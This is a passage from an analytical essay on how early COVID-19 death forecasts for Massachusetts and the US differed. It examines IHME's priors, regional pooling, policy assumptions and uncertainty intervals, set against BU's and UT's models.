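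IHME's successive forecasts for Massachusetts give mixed support. The figures in the table come from NBC Boston, a personal blog post (Greenspun 2020, *Massachusetts coronaplague forecast*), and a local news site's article, *Updated projections show later surge peak, on April 26, in Mass*. The dates are for peak hospital use, which may be why BU puts the peak at 5 May and NBC Boston puts it at 28 April for the same IHME forecast.

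| IHME release | Peak hospital use | Forecast deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 14 April | 1,782 |
| 5 April | 18 April | 8,254 |
| 8 April | 20 April | 5,625 |
| 10 April | 26 April | 6,739 |
| 13 April | 28 April | 8,219 |

Between the releases of 8 and 13 April, the forecast peak moved eight days later and the toll rose by 46%, as expected from the penalty. While the state had no order, each new release assumed a later date for the order and therefore a later peak. The 5 April release fits this pattern less well. The toll more than quadrupled while the peak moved by only four days, and in the 8 April release the toll fell by a third although the peak moved later again. New death counts must explain part of this. Weightings B and C, which IHME introduced on 5 April, may also contribute, because both penalize a state with two measures more than weighting A does.

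Connecticut's forecast rose even more steeply than Massachusetts's, from 378 deaths in late March to 5,426 in mid-April. Unless IHME also penalised Connecticut heavily, something other than the missing order was raising forecasts in New England.

The switch to phone data supports the explanation better. When IHME revised its forecasts on 17 April, it said that people in certain states, especially in the South, had cut their movements earlier than its model had predicted. This comes close to admitting that using closure dates alone had made the forecasts for some states too pessimistic, and it fits Marsland and Mehta's suggestion that Florida was a similar case. For Massachusetts, the new weights reduced the delay that each day without an order added to the expected peak, from between 0.33 and 1 day to between 0.08 and 0.28 days. The same arithmetic puts the expected peak between 15 and 24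 April, even with the longer three-week wait for an order that IHME now assumed. NPR's article, last updated on 20 April, gives a peak of 20 April, but it still describes the one-week wait, so that date may come from an older release. In a later report, Boston 25 News gives IHME totals of about 4,200 and, a week afterwards, more than 5,600. Both are well below 8,219, but by then IHME had also changed the curve and had more data.

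BU's explanation is therefore probably right in part, but Marsland and Mehta did not refit the model to test it. Both teams published their code, so an analyst could run IHME's April model as if Massachusetts had issued an order on time and see how much of the gap remains.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The same approach works for any pair of forecasts that share a curve:

1. Fit both models to the same death counts, up to the same day, and check that each reproduces its published forecast at least roughly.
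2. Starting from one model, replace a single assumption with the other model's version. For Massachusetts this might be the stay-at-home order, the prior on γ, the prior on αβ or the blend of short-term and long-term fits.
3. Refit, and record the new N, T and σ and how well the curve fits the recent deaths.
4. Keep that change, make the next one, and continue until the first model has become the second.
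5. Repeat the whole sequence in a different order.

The last step is necessary because the effect of one assumption depends on the others already in place. For example, a bell curve with BU's peak date for Massachusetts, 14 April, and a width of 10 days can be changed into one with IHME's peak date, 5 May, and the 18-day width needed to match recent deaths with that peak. Cumulative deaths on 15 April stay at 1,108 throughout.

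| Order of changes | Start | After one change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak date, then width | 2,050 | 48,700 | 8,320 |
| Width, then peak date | 2,050 | 2,120 | 8,320 |

If the analyst changes the peak date before the width, the later peak appears to add more than 46,000 deaths and the wider bell to remove 40,000. In the opposite order, the wider bell adds about 70 deaths and the later peak adds the remaining 6,200. Both accounts are correct, but an analyst who ran only one would report a misleading cause.

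Ratios are easier to compare than differences here. The later peak multiplies the toll by 24 or by 3.9, depending on which assumption is changed first, and the wider bell multiplies it by 0.17 or by 1.03. With a handful of assumptions, an analyst can change them in every possible order and report the average ratio for each one along with its range. A wide range means that an assumption's effect depends on the others, so it doesn't account for a fixed share of the gap. A full refit would give less extreme numbers than this example, because a peak on 5 May with a width of 10 days fits the recent deaths badly. Step 3 includes the quality of the fit for the same reason.

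### When the prior and the data disagree

A forecaster with only one model can still measure how much its prior matters. One method is power-scaling, which means raising the prior to a power slightly above or below 1 and measuring how far the result moves. For a normal prior, this multiplies the precision by that power. In the example with a data estimate of 8 ± 2 days and a prior of 11 ± 1, halving the prior's precision gives a width of 10.0 days and doubling it gives 10.7. The width hardly changes, but the toll in the region with 50 deaths a day rises from about 3,860 to 4,810. The forecaster should therefore check how sensitive the toll is, not only the parameter with the prior.

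The R package priorsense estimates these effects from a single fit by reweighting the thousands of parameter values that a simulation-based method draws. This would suit UT's model, which already draws them. IHME's program finds one best estimate, so an analyst would have to refit the model with each version of the prior.

The same calculation can be done for the data by raising their probability to a power. If the result changes with the strength of the prior and also with the strength of the data, the two probably conflict. If it changes with the strength of the prior but hardly with that of the data, the data probably provide little information.

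Precision weighting does not reveal such a conflict. In the example with a longer record, the data give 8 ± 0.5 days and the prior gives 11 ± 1. These estimates are 2.7 combined standard errors apart, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if both were sound. The formula still returns 8.6 days with a standard error of 0.45, smaller than that of either source. A forecaster who sees a gap like this should find out why the region differs before trusting the average. A prior with heavier tails than the normal distribution is a useful safeguard, because it influences the estimate less as the data move away from it.

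IHME ran into such a conflict in New York. *Appendix B* shows that the long-term fit to data up to mid-April, which was closely tied to the closure score, ran below the state's recorded deaths and could not follow their long, flat peak. The closure prior may have been wrong for New York, or perhaps no single bell could have fitted the state's deaths. IHME settled on the second explanation and replaced the bell with its weighted sum of 13 bells. It kept the priors on γ and αβ, which still determined the shape of each bell.

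## How far one region should inform another

IHME's closure prior came mostly from Wuhan, Italy and Spain, and it may explain most of the gap between the two Massachusetts forecasts. Whether IHME was right to apply it to an American state depends on how similar the places are and how informative the state's own death data already are.

### No, complete and partial pooling

A forecaster can use a region's own deaths to estimate the number of days from closure to peak deaths, with standard error s. The true number varies between regions around a common mean, with standard deviation τ.

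Without pooling, the typical error is s. With complete pooling, every region gets the common mean, and the typical error is τ. Partial pooling averages the region's own estimate and the common mean, weighting each by its precision, and its typical error is

sτ / √(s² + τ²)

which is smaller than both s and τ. Suppose τ is 4 days. For a state with only a few days of deaths, s might be 12 days. Partial pooling then gives an error of 3.8 days, hardly better than complete pooling. When s is also 4 days, partial pooling gives 2.8 and clearly beats both alternatives. Once s has fallen to 1 day, the other regions add almost nothing.

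The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the common mean and τ, and that the regions are draws from one population. The second assumption means that the forecaster has no reason to expect a region to peak earlier or later than the rest, after allowing for the covariates and before seeing that region's deaths.

If a region does not belong to the population, pooling can make its forecast worse. For a region whose true value lies d days from the group's mean, partial pooling has a smaller mean squared error than the region's own estimate only when

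d² < 2τ² + s²

With τ at 4 days and s at 12, the region can lie up to 13 days from the mean and still benefit from the reference group. With s at 1 day, the limit is under 6 days. A poorly matched group can therefore help a state with a week of death data and harm the same state a month later, although by then the group has little weight.

### IHME's two stages

In IHME's joint fit to the places past their peak, only γ, which turns a closure score into a peak date, varied around a shared mean. Each place had its own growth parameter α and final death rate p, according to *Appendix B*, and the short-term version did not shrink these towards a common value. The second stage fitted each location separately, using the prior on γ from the joint fit.

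So a state whose deaths were still climbing received information about peak timing from other states but did not influence its neighbours' expected peaks, however many deaths it had recorded. The spread in peak times that IHME passed on may also have been too small. In the long-term version, the joint fit held the γ values within about a day of one another, so their standard deviation partly reflected a constraint IHME had chosen.

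IHME also borrowed information between regions in smaller ways. It used hospital admissions to estimate provisional deaths for the next eight days, and for places with little data of their own, it used the average ratio of deaths to admissions.

In mid-April, Wyoming had almost no data and was the only state that had not yet passed IHME's death threshold. IHME used the experience of other places to estimate from Wyoming's case count when the state would reach the threshold, then applied the model's epidemic curve. The resulting forecast, in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, put Wyoming among the states with the most deaths per head, alongside New York and New Jersey, most likely because the level of the curve came almost entirely from harder-hit places.

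### Choosing the places past their peak

IHME's automatic detector looked for candidates for the joint fit by fitting a smooth curve to the logarithm of each place's daily deaths and finding a point where the curve was almost flat, with a slope below 0.005 a day. The curve also had to bend downwards, and the place needed at least 20 days of data. With the 10 April data, IHME's experts cut the detector's 31 candidates to 19, which *Appendix B* describes only as "expert consensus".

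IHME's list of places judged to have peaked changed within days. On 5 April, IHME (2020) named seven places besides Wuhan: Madrid and Castile-La Mancha in Spain, and Tuscany, Emilia-Romagna, Liguria, Piedmont and Lombardy in Italy. Its list of 13 locations for 14 April leaves out Castile-La Mancha, Tuscany and Piedmont. Deaths there may have risen again, or IHME may have changed its mind about them. Either way, the prior depended on judging whether a place had peaked, which is hard to tell at the time.

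### Why places that peaked early can mislead

A list of places past their peak overrepresents epidemics that peak quickly, because slower ones have not peaked yet. For example, if the time from closure to peak averages 28 days across all places, with a standard deviation of 7, and every place closed 25 days ago, only a third will have peaked. Those places will average 20.4 days, with a standard deviation of 3.7, while the rest will average 31.8 days.

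A prior from the early third is 11 days too early for the places that need a forecast, and its spread is about half the true spread. By the rule above, it would improve a typical late state's estimate only while the state's own standard error exceeded about 10 days. An earlier peak also means a lower final toll, so the forecasts would be too low.

IHME's actual bias was probably smaller, because places closed at different times and the closure score accounted for some of the differences between them. The 20-day minimum also reduced the bias by favouring older outbreaks, in which slow peaks had had time to occur.

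Some evidence suggests that the places that peaked early were unrepresentative. In its April paper, IHME reported that the peak lasted much longer in Liguria and New York than in Madrid, that long peaks substantially raised total deaths, and that nobody knew why places differed. In May, IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020) mentioned flatter and longer peaks as one reason for the increase. It attributed the increase mainly to states lifting their distancing rules, so the revision does not measure how much error came from relying on the early peaks.

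### The argument over foreign data

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, questioned whether the regions belonged to one population. They pointed out that IHME's model assumes the timing of distancing explains every systematic difference between regions and the rest is random. They thought this was probably wrong, because China had imposed stricter measures than other countries after only 17 deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early. The countries that flattened their curves first may have been the ones best able to control the virus. If so, they would be unrepresentative even after every epidemic had ended.

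UT pooled only American states for a similar reason. Airhart notes that distancing in Wuhan differed from distancing in the United States. *Effect of mitigation measures on the spreading of COVID-19 in hard-hit states* also argues that the effects of distancing cannot be carried over from one country to another, and that by mid-April the spread had slowed enough in most states to provide evidence of their own.

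IHME argued that a forecaster has to learn about peaks from places that have had one, which in late March meant Wuhan. On 5 April it said that the seven new places made its estimates of state peaks stronger. Theo Vos, a professor at IHME, said in KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* that the institute was growing more confident in a curve shape informed by places outside the United States. IHME also relied less on other places than its critics sometimes implied. By April, it estimated a state's final death rate from the state's own data, at least where there were enough deaths, and used the foreign places mainly to estimate the link between closure and peak.

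I find IHME's argument strong for March and weaker for each week after that.

American states were slowly starting to produce evidence about peaks. As of 17 April, only New York and Louisiana had at least an 80% chance of being past their peak by 19 April, according to UT's model. A pool of American states therefore held plenty of data on how deaths grow under American policies but little on how they peak. The foreign places provided more data on peaks but little on growth under American policies.

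BU fitted each region alone, on the grounds that governments count deaths in very different ways. This is a good reason not to pool final tolls, but a weaker one not to pool peak dates or widths. If a region consistently records half its deaths, its recorded toll is halved but its peak date and width stay the same. If the recorded share changes during the epidemic, the recorded peak date and width can change too. Jewell and colleagues note that a lack of testing hides deaths mostly at the start, and that reporting delays make early growth look slower.

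In April China added 1,290 deaths to Wuhan's toll, an increase of 50%, as Good Morning America's *China increases Wuhan coronavirus death toll by 50%* reported. IHME left these deaths out of its model because they had occurred over the previous months and nobody had assigned them to specific days. If most of them came early, Wuhan's true peak was earlier than the one IHME used.

BU's results also give a reason to pool. The fitted widths were so similar across regions that Marsland and Mehta suggested the width may be a property of the virus. If so, a shared prior on the width would have narrowed their widest intervals at little risk. But IHME reported marked variation in how steeply deaths rose. The similarity in BU's widths may also be partly an artefact, because fits made too early tend to put the peak near the last day of data.

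Fitting alone also had a clear cost. It left 20 states, and three-quarters of the 322 regions in BU's data, without a forecast.

### One state under three reference groups

The next table uses the earlier example of a region with 50 deaths a day, growing by about 16% a day. Suppose the region is a state that closed ten days ago, and the peak estimated from its own deaths is 30 days after closure, with a standard error of 8 days. All the numbers for the state and the reference groups are illustrative. The level and growth of deaths are the same in every row, so each peak date implies one final toll.

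| Reference group | Closure to peak in the group (days) | Combined estimate (days) | Days until the peak | Final toll N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 ± 8 | 20 | 6,490 |
| Wuhan alone | 27 ± 3 | 27.4 ± 2.8 | 17.4 | 4,960 |
| Peaked locations | 22 ± 4 | 23.6 ± 3.6 | 13.6 | 3,310 |
| US states | 32 ± 8 | 31 ± 5.7 | 21 | 7,160 |

The forecast for the state more than doubles when it is informed by the US states instead of the peaked locations, although the state's own death data are the same. The peaked locations also give a much narrower estimate, which would be misleading if they were the wrong group to use.

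Another problem with the Wuhan row is that the forecaster has to make up the ± 3, because one place supplies a mean but no spread between places. With ± 8, the forecast would be 5,570 deaths.

A forecaster who finds the foreign places informative but doubts that they match the state can widen the prior. Adding a standard deviation of 6 days for this doubt changes the prior from 22 ± 4 days to 22 ± 7.2 days, and the forecast toll becomes 4,110 deaths. The choice of group matters less as the state's record grows. When the state's own standard error falls to 2 days, the combined estimates for the three groups are between 28.4 and 30.1 days.

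### Testing the choice

The published results do not show which group of reference places was better, because the forecasts being compared also differ in other ways. IHME went from one reference place to eight between 2 and 5 April, and its forecast of total US deaths fell from 93,531 (as reprinted by Manchester Ink Link) to 81,766. But in the same release, IHME also dropped the model version that tied the death rate to closures and changed how it calculated its intervals. UT compared its accuracy with IHME's, but the two models also use different covariates and treat errors differently.

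IHME's own test of its predictions is too lenient to show how far one region should inform another. IHME withheld the later deaths in one location and predicted them using all the data from every other location, including data from after the forecast date.

A fairer test uses only what was known on a past date, including which places had passed their peak. The forecaster then predicts regions that have peaked since, once with each reference group and once with none, keeping the rest of the model the same. Eight of the 13 locations on IHME's 14 April list of places past their peak were not on its 5 April list, including Catalonia, Lazio and King County in Washington State. An analyst could predict their peaks from the eight places on the earlier list, using only data up to 5 April.

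But those regions also peaked fairly early, so the test should be repeated after the first wave with the slower regions included. To judge whether data transfer between countries, the analyst should leave out a whole country at a time. Neighbouring states share policies and reporting habits, so thirty of them provide much less evidence than thirty independent regions would.

The comparison should cover the size and direction of errors in both the peak date and the logarithm of the final toll, grouped by how many days of deaths each region had on the frozen date. If the held-out regions mostly peak later than predicted, the reference group consists of places that peaked early. If pooling reduces errors for regions with under two weeks of deaths but increases them for regions with more, the forecaster knows roughly when to stop relying on the group.

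## What each forecast assumes about future policy

Priors and reference groups help a forecaster predict how an epidemic will unfold under a given set of restrictions. Forecasting deaths months ahead also requires assumptions about which restrictions will be in place, and IHME, BU and UT made different ones.

### Forecasts and conditional projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if some condition held, whether or not the person making it thinks the condition is likely. In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, S. Andrew Schroeder (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist who expects a hurricane to stay at sea and strengthen, but also projects that it would weaken if it reached land.

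British government modellers distinguish three kinds of model output. At a workshop described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London separated forecasts, which attach probabilities to future outcomes, from projections, which extend the present with conditions held constant, and scenarios, which assume that conditions change. By these definitions, BU and UT made projections. IHME's numbers for a state without a stay-at-home order came from a scenario, because IHME assumed the state would issue one.

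Two forecasts can describe the epidemic so far identically and still give different death totals because they assume different future policies. In May 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published death forecasts from many teams. According to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020), a team at MIT assumed that current restrictions would last indefinitely, while a team at Columbia University assumed that contacts between people would rise by 5% a week once a state reopened. Suppose that each patient in a newly reopened state infects 0.95 others on average. The epidemic would slowly shrink under the MIT assumption, but under Columbia's the figure would reach about 1.15 after four weeks and the epidemic would grow. Both projections could be correct because each describes what would happen under a different condition.

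Every epidemic model rests on assumptions. Whether its forecast can be treated as unconditional depends on how likely the assumed conditions are to hold and whether the people using the forecast can change them. A forecast of next week's deaths that assumes today's restrictions will last can be treated as unconditional for most purposes, because the restrictions probably will last and most of the people who will die next week are already infected.

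### The three conditions

IHME's forecast assumed that existing closures would stay and missing ones would follow within seven days, but it was unclear how long the closures had to last. Michigan Public (2020), carrying an NPR report, gave 1 June as the end date, and the heading on IHME's website specified full social distancing through May. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts for the United States*, last reviewed on 19 April, instead described distancing that would stay until deaths fell below 0.3 per million people, which IHME expected at the end of May. But in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, states reach this level on dates from 4 May to 29 June. By the CDC's description, the slowest states would have to keep their closures a month longer than the website implied.

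IHME's accounts of its 17 April version also conflict. The April paper allows 21 days for missing closures to be put in place, but IHME announced in its press release that the model "no longer assumes any future changes in social distancing mandates". The earlier estimates for Massachusetts used the 21-day assumption because the paper is the fuller account.

The August total also depended on what happened after distancing ended. IHME suggested that Vermont, West Virginia, Montana and Hawaii might relax some measures from 4 May if they could test widely, trace contacts, isolate patients and restrict large gatherings. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who was not part of IHME, told Quartz that he worried about the assumption that such containment would succeed.

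BU assumed that each region's current policies would continue until its curve levelled off. Its total for Italy therefore assumed a lockdown, and its total for Sweden assumed cancelled public events and an information campaign. Marsland and Mehta state that their model cannot predict what would happen if a country changed its policies.

UT assumed that people's movements would stay at their latest seven-day average. This had a limited effect on its forecasts for the next two weeks, because deaths lag behind infections. For three of its four measures of distancing, UT averaged past movements with weights centred 23.5 days before the day of death, with a standard deviation of 6 days, so the forecasts depended mostly on movements that had already happened. The table shows how much of the weight falls on days after the last data.

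| Days ahead | Share of the weight on assumed movements |
|---|---|
| 7 | under 1% |
| 14 | 6% |
| 21 | 34% |
| 28 | 77% |

The fourth measure was a plain average of the previous seven days, so it depended on the assumption sooner. Even so, at UT's limit of two to three weeks, the assumption mattered little unless people's behaviour changed abruptly, though at four weeks it would have dominated the forecast.

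### Which disagreements the conditions explain

The policy assumptions do not explain the gap between the two forecasts for Massachusetts. IHME assumed that the state would soon issue a stay-at-home order, and BU assumed that it would not. An order should reduce deaths, yet IHME forecast four times as many as BU. Had IHME also assumed no order, its method would have put the peak even later and widened the gap.

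Policy assumptions don't explain much of the disagreement between UT and IHME either. On 17 April, IHME thought national deaths might already have peaked, but Airhart reports that UT gave that only a 17% chance and put the chance of a peak by 7 May at 80%. The infections behind nearly all of those deaths had already occurred, so the two teams were answering almost the same question and at most one could be right.

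Sweden is a better example of two models forecasting deaths under different policies. IHME applied its assumption about missing closures to European countries too, so its Swedish total assumed that the country would soon close its schools and businesses and order people to stay at home. BU's forecast was for Sweden under its existing policies. A Swedish hospital would have had little use for IHME's number unless it expected the government to change its policy.

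### Was IHME making a forecast?

In early April, IHME's central forecast was about 60,000 deaths in the United States. The country had recorded 107,000 by the end of May, and critics had concluded well before then that the model had failed. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* makes the same comparison and notes that deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April.

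Schroeder argues that the critics misread the model. The website's heading stated the condition, and so did the research question in IHME's March paper. IHME explained the basis for many parts of its model but, according to Schroeder, never argued that the states would actually close, as a forecaster would have to. Many state and federal officials were also clearly reluctant to impose strict measures. Schroeder compares the model to an economic projection titled "Assuming Trump Wins Re-election". Once polls made that outcome unlikely, the projection should not be read as a forecast, whatever its makers intended.

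If this is right, the higher death toll cannot refute the model, because the condition never held. Schroeder adds that the White House misused the model when it cited the results in support of a short extension of its distancing guidelines. IHME had projected the effect of about two months of strict closures and nothing else. And if the projection was accurate, then the difference between 107,000 and 60,000, about 47,000 deaths by the end of May, was the cost of not closing fully. (Schroeder was a visiting fellow at IHME in 2010 and has written with Murray, its director, but based the argument only on public material.)

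Murray's comments, however, suggest that he was making a forecast rather than a purely conditional projection. "We were willing to make a forecast," he told Politico, and he was surprised that most states had not adopted the distancing that the model assumed. He would have had no reason to be surprised if the projection had been purely conditional. IHME called its first release a forecast, although the subtitle began "Assuming Strong Social Distancing". The April paper opens with planners' need for forecasts of "the most likely trajectory", but near its end limits the results to a scenario in which distancing mandates continue. IHME did mention in passing that it expected the closures because nearly all states had been adopting such measures rapidly.

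By July, Murray was saying that his team had made clear that controlling the epidemic "required the social distancing mandates to be in place" (Digby's Blog, 2020, reproducing a New York Times report). IHME's modellers also said they had often cautioned Deborah Birx, the White House's response coordinator, or her staff that their results assumed distancing until 1 June.

IHME seems to have thought in late March that its condition was likely to be met, so it treated a conditional projection as a forecast. That was reasonable while states were closing one after another, but became less so as the remaining governors held out.

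The University of Washington's hospitals, for which IHME built the model, needed a forecast of how many patients would actually come, because they used the numbers to decide how much elective surgery to suspend and how many wards to convert. Schroeder accepts this but points out that Seattle had imposed strict distancing early, so the projection may have amounted to a forecast there. It would not have been a forecast for a hospital in Boston, where the governor had refused to issue the order that IHME assumed.

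A governor deciding whether to close a state needs a separate projection of deaths for each option. A single forecast already includes a guess about what the governor will decide, so it can't be used to compare the options. The early IHME model offered only one projection.

### Does the condition rescue the 60,000?

Schroeder is right that a forecast's death total cannot be judged if the policy it assumed was not followed. But the timing of the deaths allows a rough check that does not depend on that assumption.

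The early April version assumed that the remaining states would close by about 15 April. Later closures could not have prevented the deaths of people already infected. If UT's weights describe the delay from infection to death, and the 47,000 deaths in May were spread evenly over the month, about 27% of them, or roughly 12,500, were among people infected by 15 April. Almost everyone who died in April had also been infected by then. So even if all transmission in the United States had stopped on 15 April, the toll by the end of May would have been about 72,000.

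IHME's central figure was therefore too low on either reading, and some of the 47,000 deaths that Schroeder attributes to policy reflect the model's error. Schroeder also notes that Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, which suggests that the US could have limited deaths to 60,000. That may have been possible with early enough action, but by mid-April too many Americans were already infected.

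The margin of 12,000 deaths is not huge, and reporting changes may account for part of it. New York City had just begun to add presumptive deaths, which IHME left out of its peak estimate on 17 April. IHME's interval that day extended to 140,381 and comfortably included the actual toll at the end of May. The check is evidence against the central figure, but the interval needs a separate test.

### From 81,000 to 143,000

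IHME changed its US total many times before it changed the condition.

| IHME release | Central US total | Assumption about distancing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | Missing closures within 7 days, then all stay |
| 2 April | 93,531 | Same |
| 5 April | 81,766 | Same |
| 8 April | About 60,000 | Same |
| 13 April | 68,841 | Same |
| 17 April | 60,308 | Missing closures within 21 days, or no further changes |
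| 20 May | 143,357 | States are easing their restrictions |

The forecast death total fell by more than a third between 2 and 8 April under the same policy assumption, so new data and changes of method must explain those early shifts. IHME credited "a massive infusion of new data" for the changes in its 5 April release.

IHME's estimate nearly doubled on 4 May for several reasons. IHME dropped the assumption that all states would keep strict distancing through at least the end of May. It also replaced its curve-fitting model with one that used the curve only as a first stage and added a transmission model. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* dates the last forecast from the curve-fitting model to 29 April.

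IHME blamed mainly the failed distancing assumption and partly the longer peaks, but gave no separate figure for each cause.

The timing of easing again limits how many deaths it can explain. According to Quartz, some governors planned to relax their restrictions from 24 April. By the same arithmetic, about 21,000 of the 47,000 deaths in May were of people infected after that date. Easing can have caused only some of these, because many of those people would have been infected anyway. At least 26,000 of the deaths above IHME's early April figure therefore had another cause, and longer peaks are the obvious candidate. Before reopening could have affected the number of deaths, Theo Vos of IHME had warned in Quartz that the decline might have a longer tail than the erf curve predicted.

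This arithmetic covers deaths only up to the end of May. Easing probably explains more of the increase in the forecast for June to August, when the curve-fitting model had predicted almost no deaths. IHME could have separated the causes properly by running its new model with the old condition and its old model with the latest data, and publishing both totals.

### Turning projections into a forecast

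A forecaster who has one projection for each possible policy can combine them by estimating how likely each policy is. If D is the number of deaths, the chance that it exceeds some level x is

P(D > x) = Σ p(s) · P(D > x | s)

where the sum runs over the scenarios s, p(s) is the probability of each scenario, and the last term is the chance of exceeding x if that scenario occurs. The probabilities must add up to 1. The expected number of deaths is the weighted average in the same way.

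Suppose a hospital group wants to know how many people will die in its state by August, and will rent extra space if more than 5,000 deaths are likely.

| Scenario | Probability | Expected deaths | Chance of more than 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closures last through June | 20% | 2,000 | 0% |
| Closures end in late May | 50% | 3,500 | 8% |
| Closures end on 1 May | 30% | 6,000 | 77% |
| Weighted forecast | | 3,950 | 27% |

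If the group had used the projection for continued closures as its forecast, it would have expected half as many deaths and seen no need for extra space. A second forecaster who uses the same three projections but gives the scenarios probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% expects 3,000 deaths, with an 11% chance of more than 5,000. The two forecasters disagree only about politics, so more work on the epidemic curve would not settle their disagreement.

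Policy also responds to deaths. Governors are less likely to reopen on 1 May if the epidemic is worse than expected, so treating the reopening date and the size of the epidemic as independent, as the table does, exaggerates the chance of the worst outcomes. One remedy is to define the scenario by a rule instead of a date. According to Schroeder, IHME later used a scenario in which states ease their mandates but reimpose them whenever deaths reach a threshold. It ran this alongside a scenario of steady easing and one of near-universal mask use.

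### What later scenario projects learned

In December 2020, American modelling teams formed the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which gave every team the same conditions to assume, so any remaining differences between their projections had to come from the models. Each round after the first had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spreads. Between four and nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, described in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, adopted a similar design in 2022. Modellers and staff of the EU's disease-control agency wrote its scenarios over several months of workshops.

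Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared the American scenarios with what happened. The true value of each factor was meant to fall between the two levels the scenarios assumed, and it did for 14 of the 19 factors that the evaluators could check. Vaccine uptake changes fairly smoothly, but in the rounds that specified it month by month, its true value lay between the two levels in only 55% of the weeks.

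New variants were the biggest problem, invalidating the assumptions in 7 of the 14 published rounds an average of 22 weeks after the projections began (median 16). By comparison, IHME's assumption that closures would continue held for about four weeks, until states began to reopen. The American teams took an average of five weeks between agreeing on the scenarios and publishing the results, and they cancelled one round because the Omicron variant arrived in the meantime.

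The evaluators could check the hub's scenarios about vaccination, but they tried to check those about distancing and similar measures in three rounds and could not do so in any of them. This matters for judging the 2020 forecasts, which all depended on distancing. Modellers can make such a condition easier to check by stating it as a measurable quantity, as UT did with the level of movement recorded by mobile phones.

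## Comparing the uncertainty each forecast states

None of the three teams' intervals allows for a change of policy. The intervals differ in which other errors they include, so their widths cannot be compared directly. In the mid-April forecasts for Massachusetts, the top of IHME's interval was 15 times the bottom, compared with four times for BU's. BU's interval may be narrower only because the team counted fewer kinds of error.

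### What each interval leaves out

| Source of error | BU | UT | IHME before 5 April | IHME from 5 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain curve parameters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through past errors |
| Daily scatter in the counts | No | Yes | No | Through past errors |
| Wrong curve shape | No | Partly, since movements can bend the curve | No | Only as far as it has already caused errors |
| Change of policy | No | No | No | No |

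Marsland and Mehta call their intervals lower bounds because they assume that deaths follow the erf curve exactly, that its parameters never change and that every departure from it is random. Their estimate of the random variation also tends to be low. They divide the total squared misfit by the number of data points, but fitting the curve's three parameters to those points makes the misfit smaller. Dividing by the number of points minus three would correct for this. With six points, BU's minimum, the estimated standard deviation is about 30% too small, and with 20 points it is 8% too small.

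According to *Appendix B*, IHME computed its first intervals from random draws of the average curve. For a place with no deaths yet, the spread of the draws reflected how much the fitted parameters varied between locations, and it narrowed as the place recorded more deaths. But an interval for the average curve is too narrow for the next day's count, because daily counts also scatter around the curve.

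### Errors that carry over from one day to the next

Woody and colleagues' main statistical objection to IHME was that it fitted cumulative deaths as if each day's error were independent of the last.

Suppose that the daily counts have independent errors with variance v. The error in the cumulative count on day t is the sum of the first t daily errors, so its variance is t·v. The errors on an earlier day s and a later day t share the first s daily errors, which gives

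Cov(E_s, E_t) = s·v

Corr(E_s, E_t) = √(s/t)

The errors in the totals for days 20 and 21 therefore have a correlation of 0.98. If a state records ten extra deaths on day 5, every later total is ten too high, and a method that assumes independent errors treats each of those totals as separate evidence. IHME and BU both fitted the logarithm of cumulative deaths, but taking logs roughly divides each error by that day's total, which leaves the correlations unchanged.

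For example, suppose a state averages 50 deaths a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and an analyst has 14 days of data. Averaging the daily counts estimates the rate with a standard error of 2.7. If the analyst instead fits a straight line from zero to the running total, the estimate is nearly as good, with a true standard error of 2.9. But the usual formula, which assumes independent errors, gives a standard error of 0.4. A 95% interval based on that figure contains the true rate only about a fifth of the time.

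The reported error is too small for two reasons. The formula treats 14 overlapping totals as 14 independent measurements, and it estimates the noise from how closely the totals follow the line. Running totals are smooth, so they follow the line very closely even when its slope is wrong.

King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, found the same failure in transmission models for Ebola. They simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and estimated the number of people each patient infects. The estimates were about right on average with either new or cumulative cases, but the 99% intervals from cumulative cases contained the true value only about 25% of the time. They add that forecast uncertainty grows too slowly with time when a model leaves out randomness in transmission. The erf curve also leaves out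 this randomness.

Cumulative counts are safe to use if the analyst calculates the uncertainty in another way. *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R_0 of Ebola* (2016) calculated it by simulating the epidemic repeatedly. The interval for the epidemic's characteristic growth time was 17.0 to 30.1 days with cumulative counts and 16.6 to 28.5 days with new cases.

Modellers sometimes have little choice but to use cumulative counts. *Forecasting and Uncertainty in Modeling the 2014-2015 Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* (2015) used them because health officials were reporting totals, which often fell when they reclassified cases. Subtracting each total from the next would have produced some negative daily counts. The paper acknowledges that the usual intervals might be too narrow and instead takes its bounds from a wide sample of parameter values.

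BU also assumed independent errors in cumulative deaths, so its interval for Massachusetts is probably too narrow even if the erf curve is exactly right.

### UT's model of daily deaths

UT's remedy was to fit daily deaths, using a negative binomial distribution for the scatter around the curve. The simplest distribution for counts, the Poisson, has a variance equal to its mean. The negative binomial adds a second term:

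Var(y_t) = λ_t + λ_t²/r

where y_t is the number of deaths on day t, λ_t is the curve's value for that day, and r controls the extra scatter. A small r means noisy counts, and as r becomes very large the distribution approaches the Poisson.

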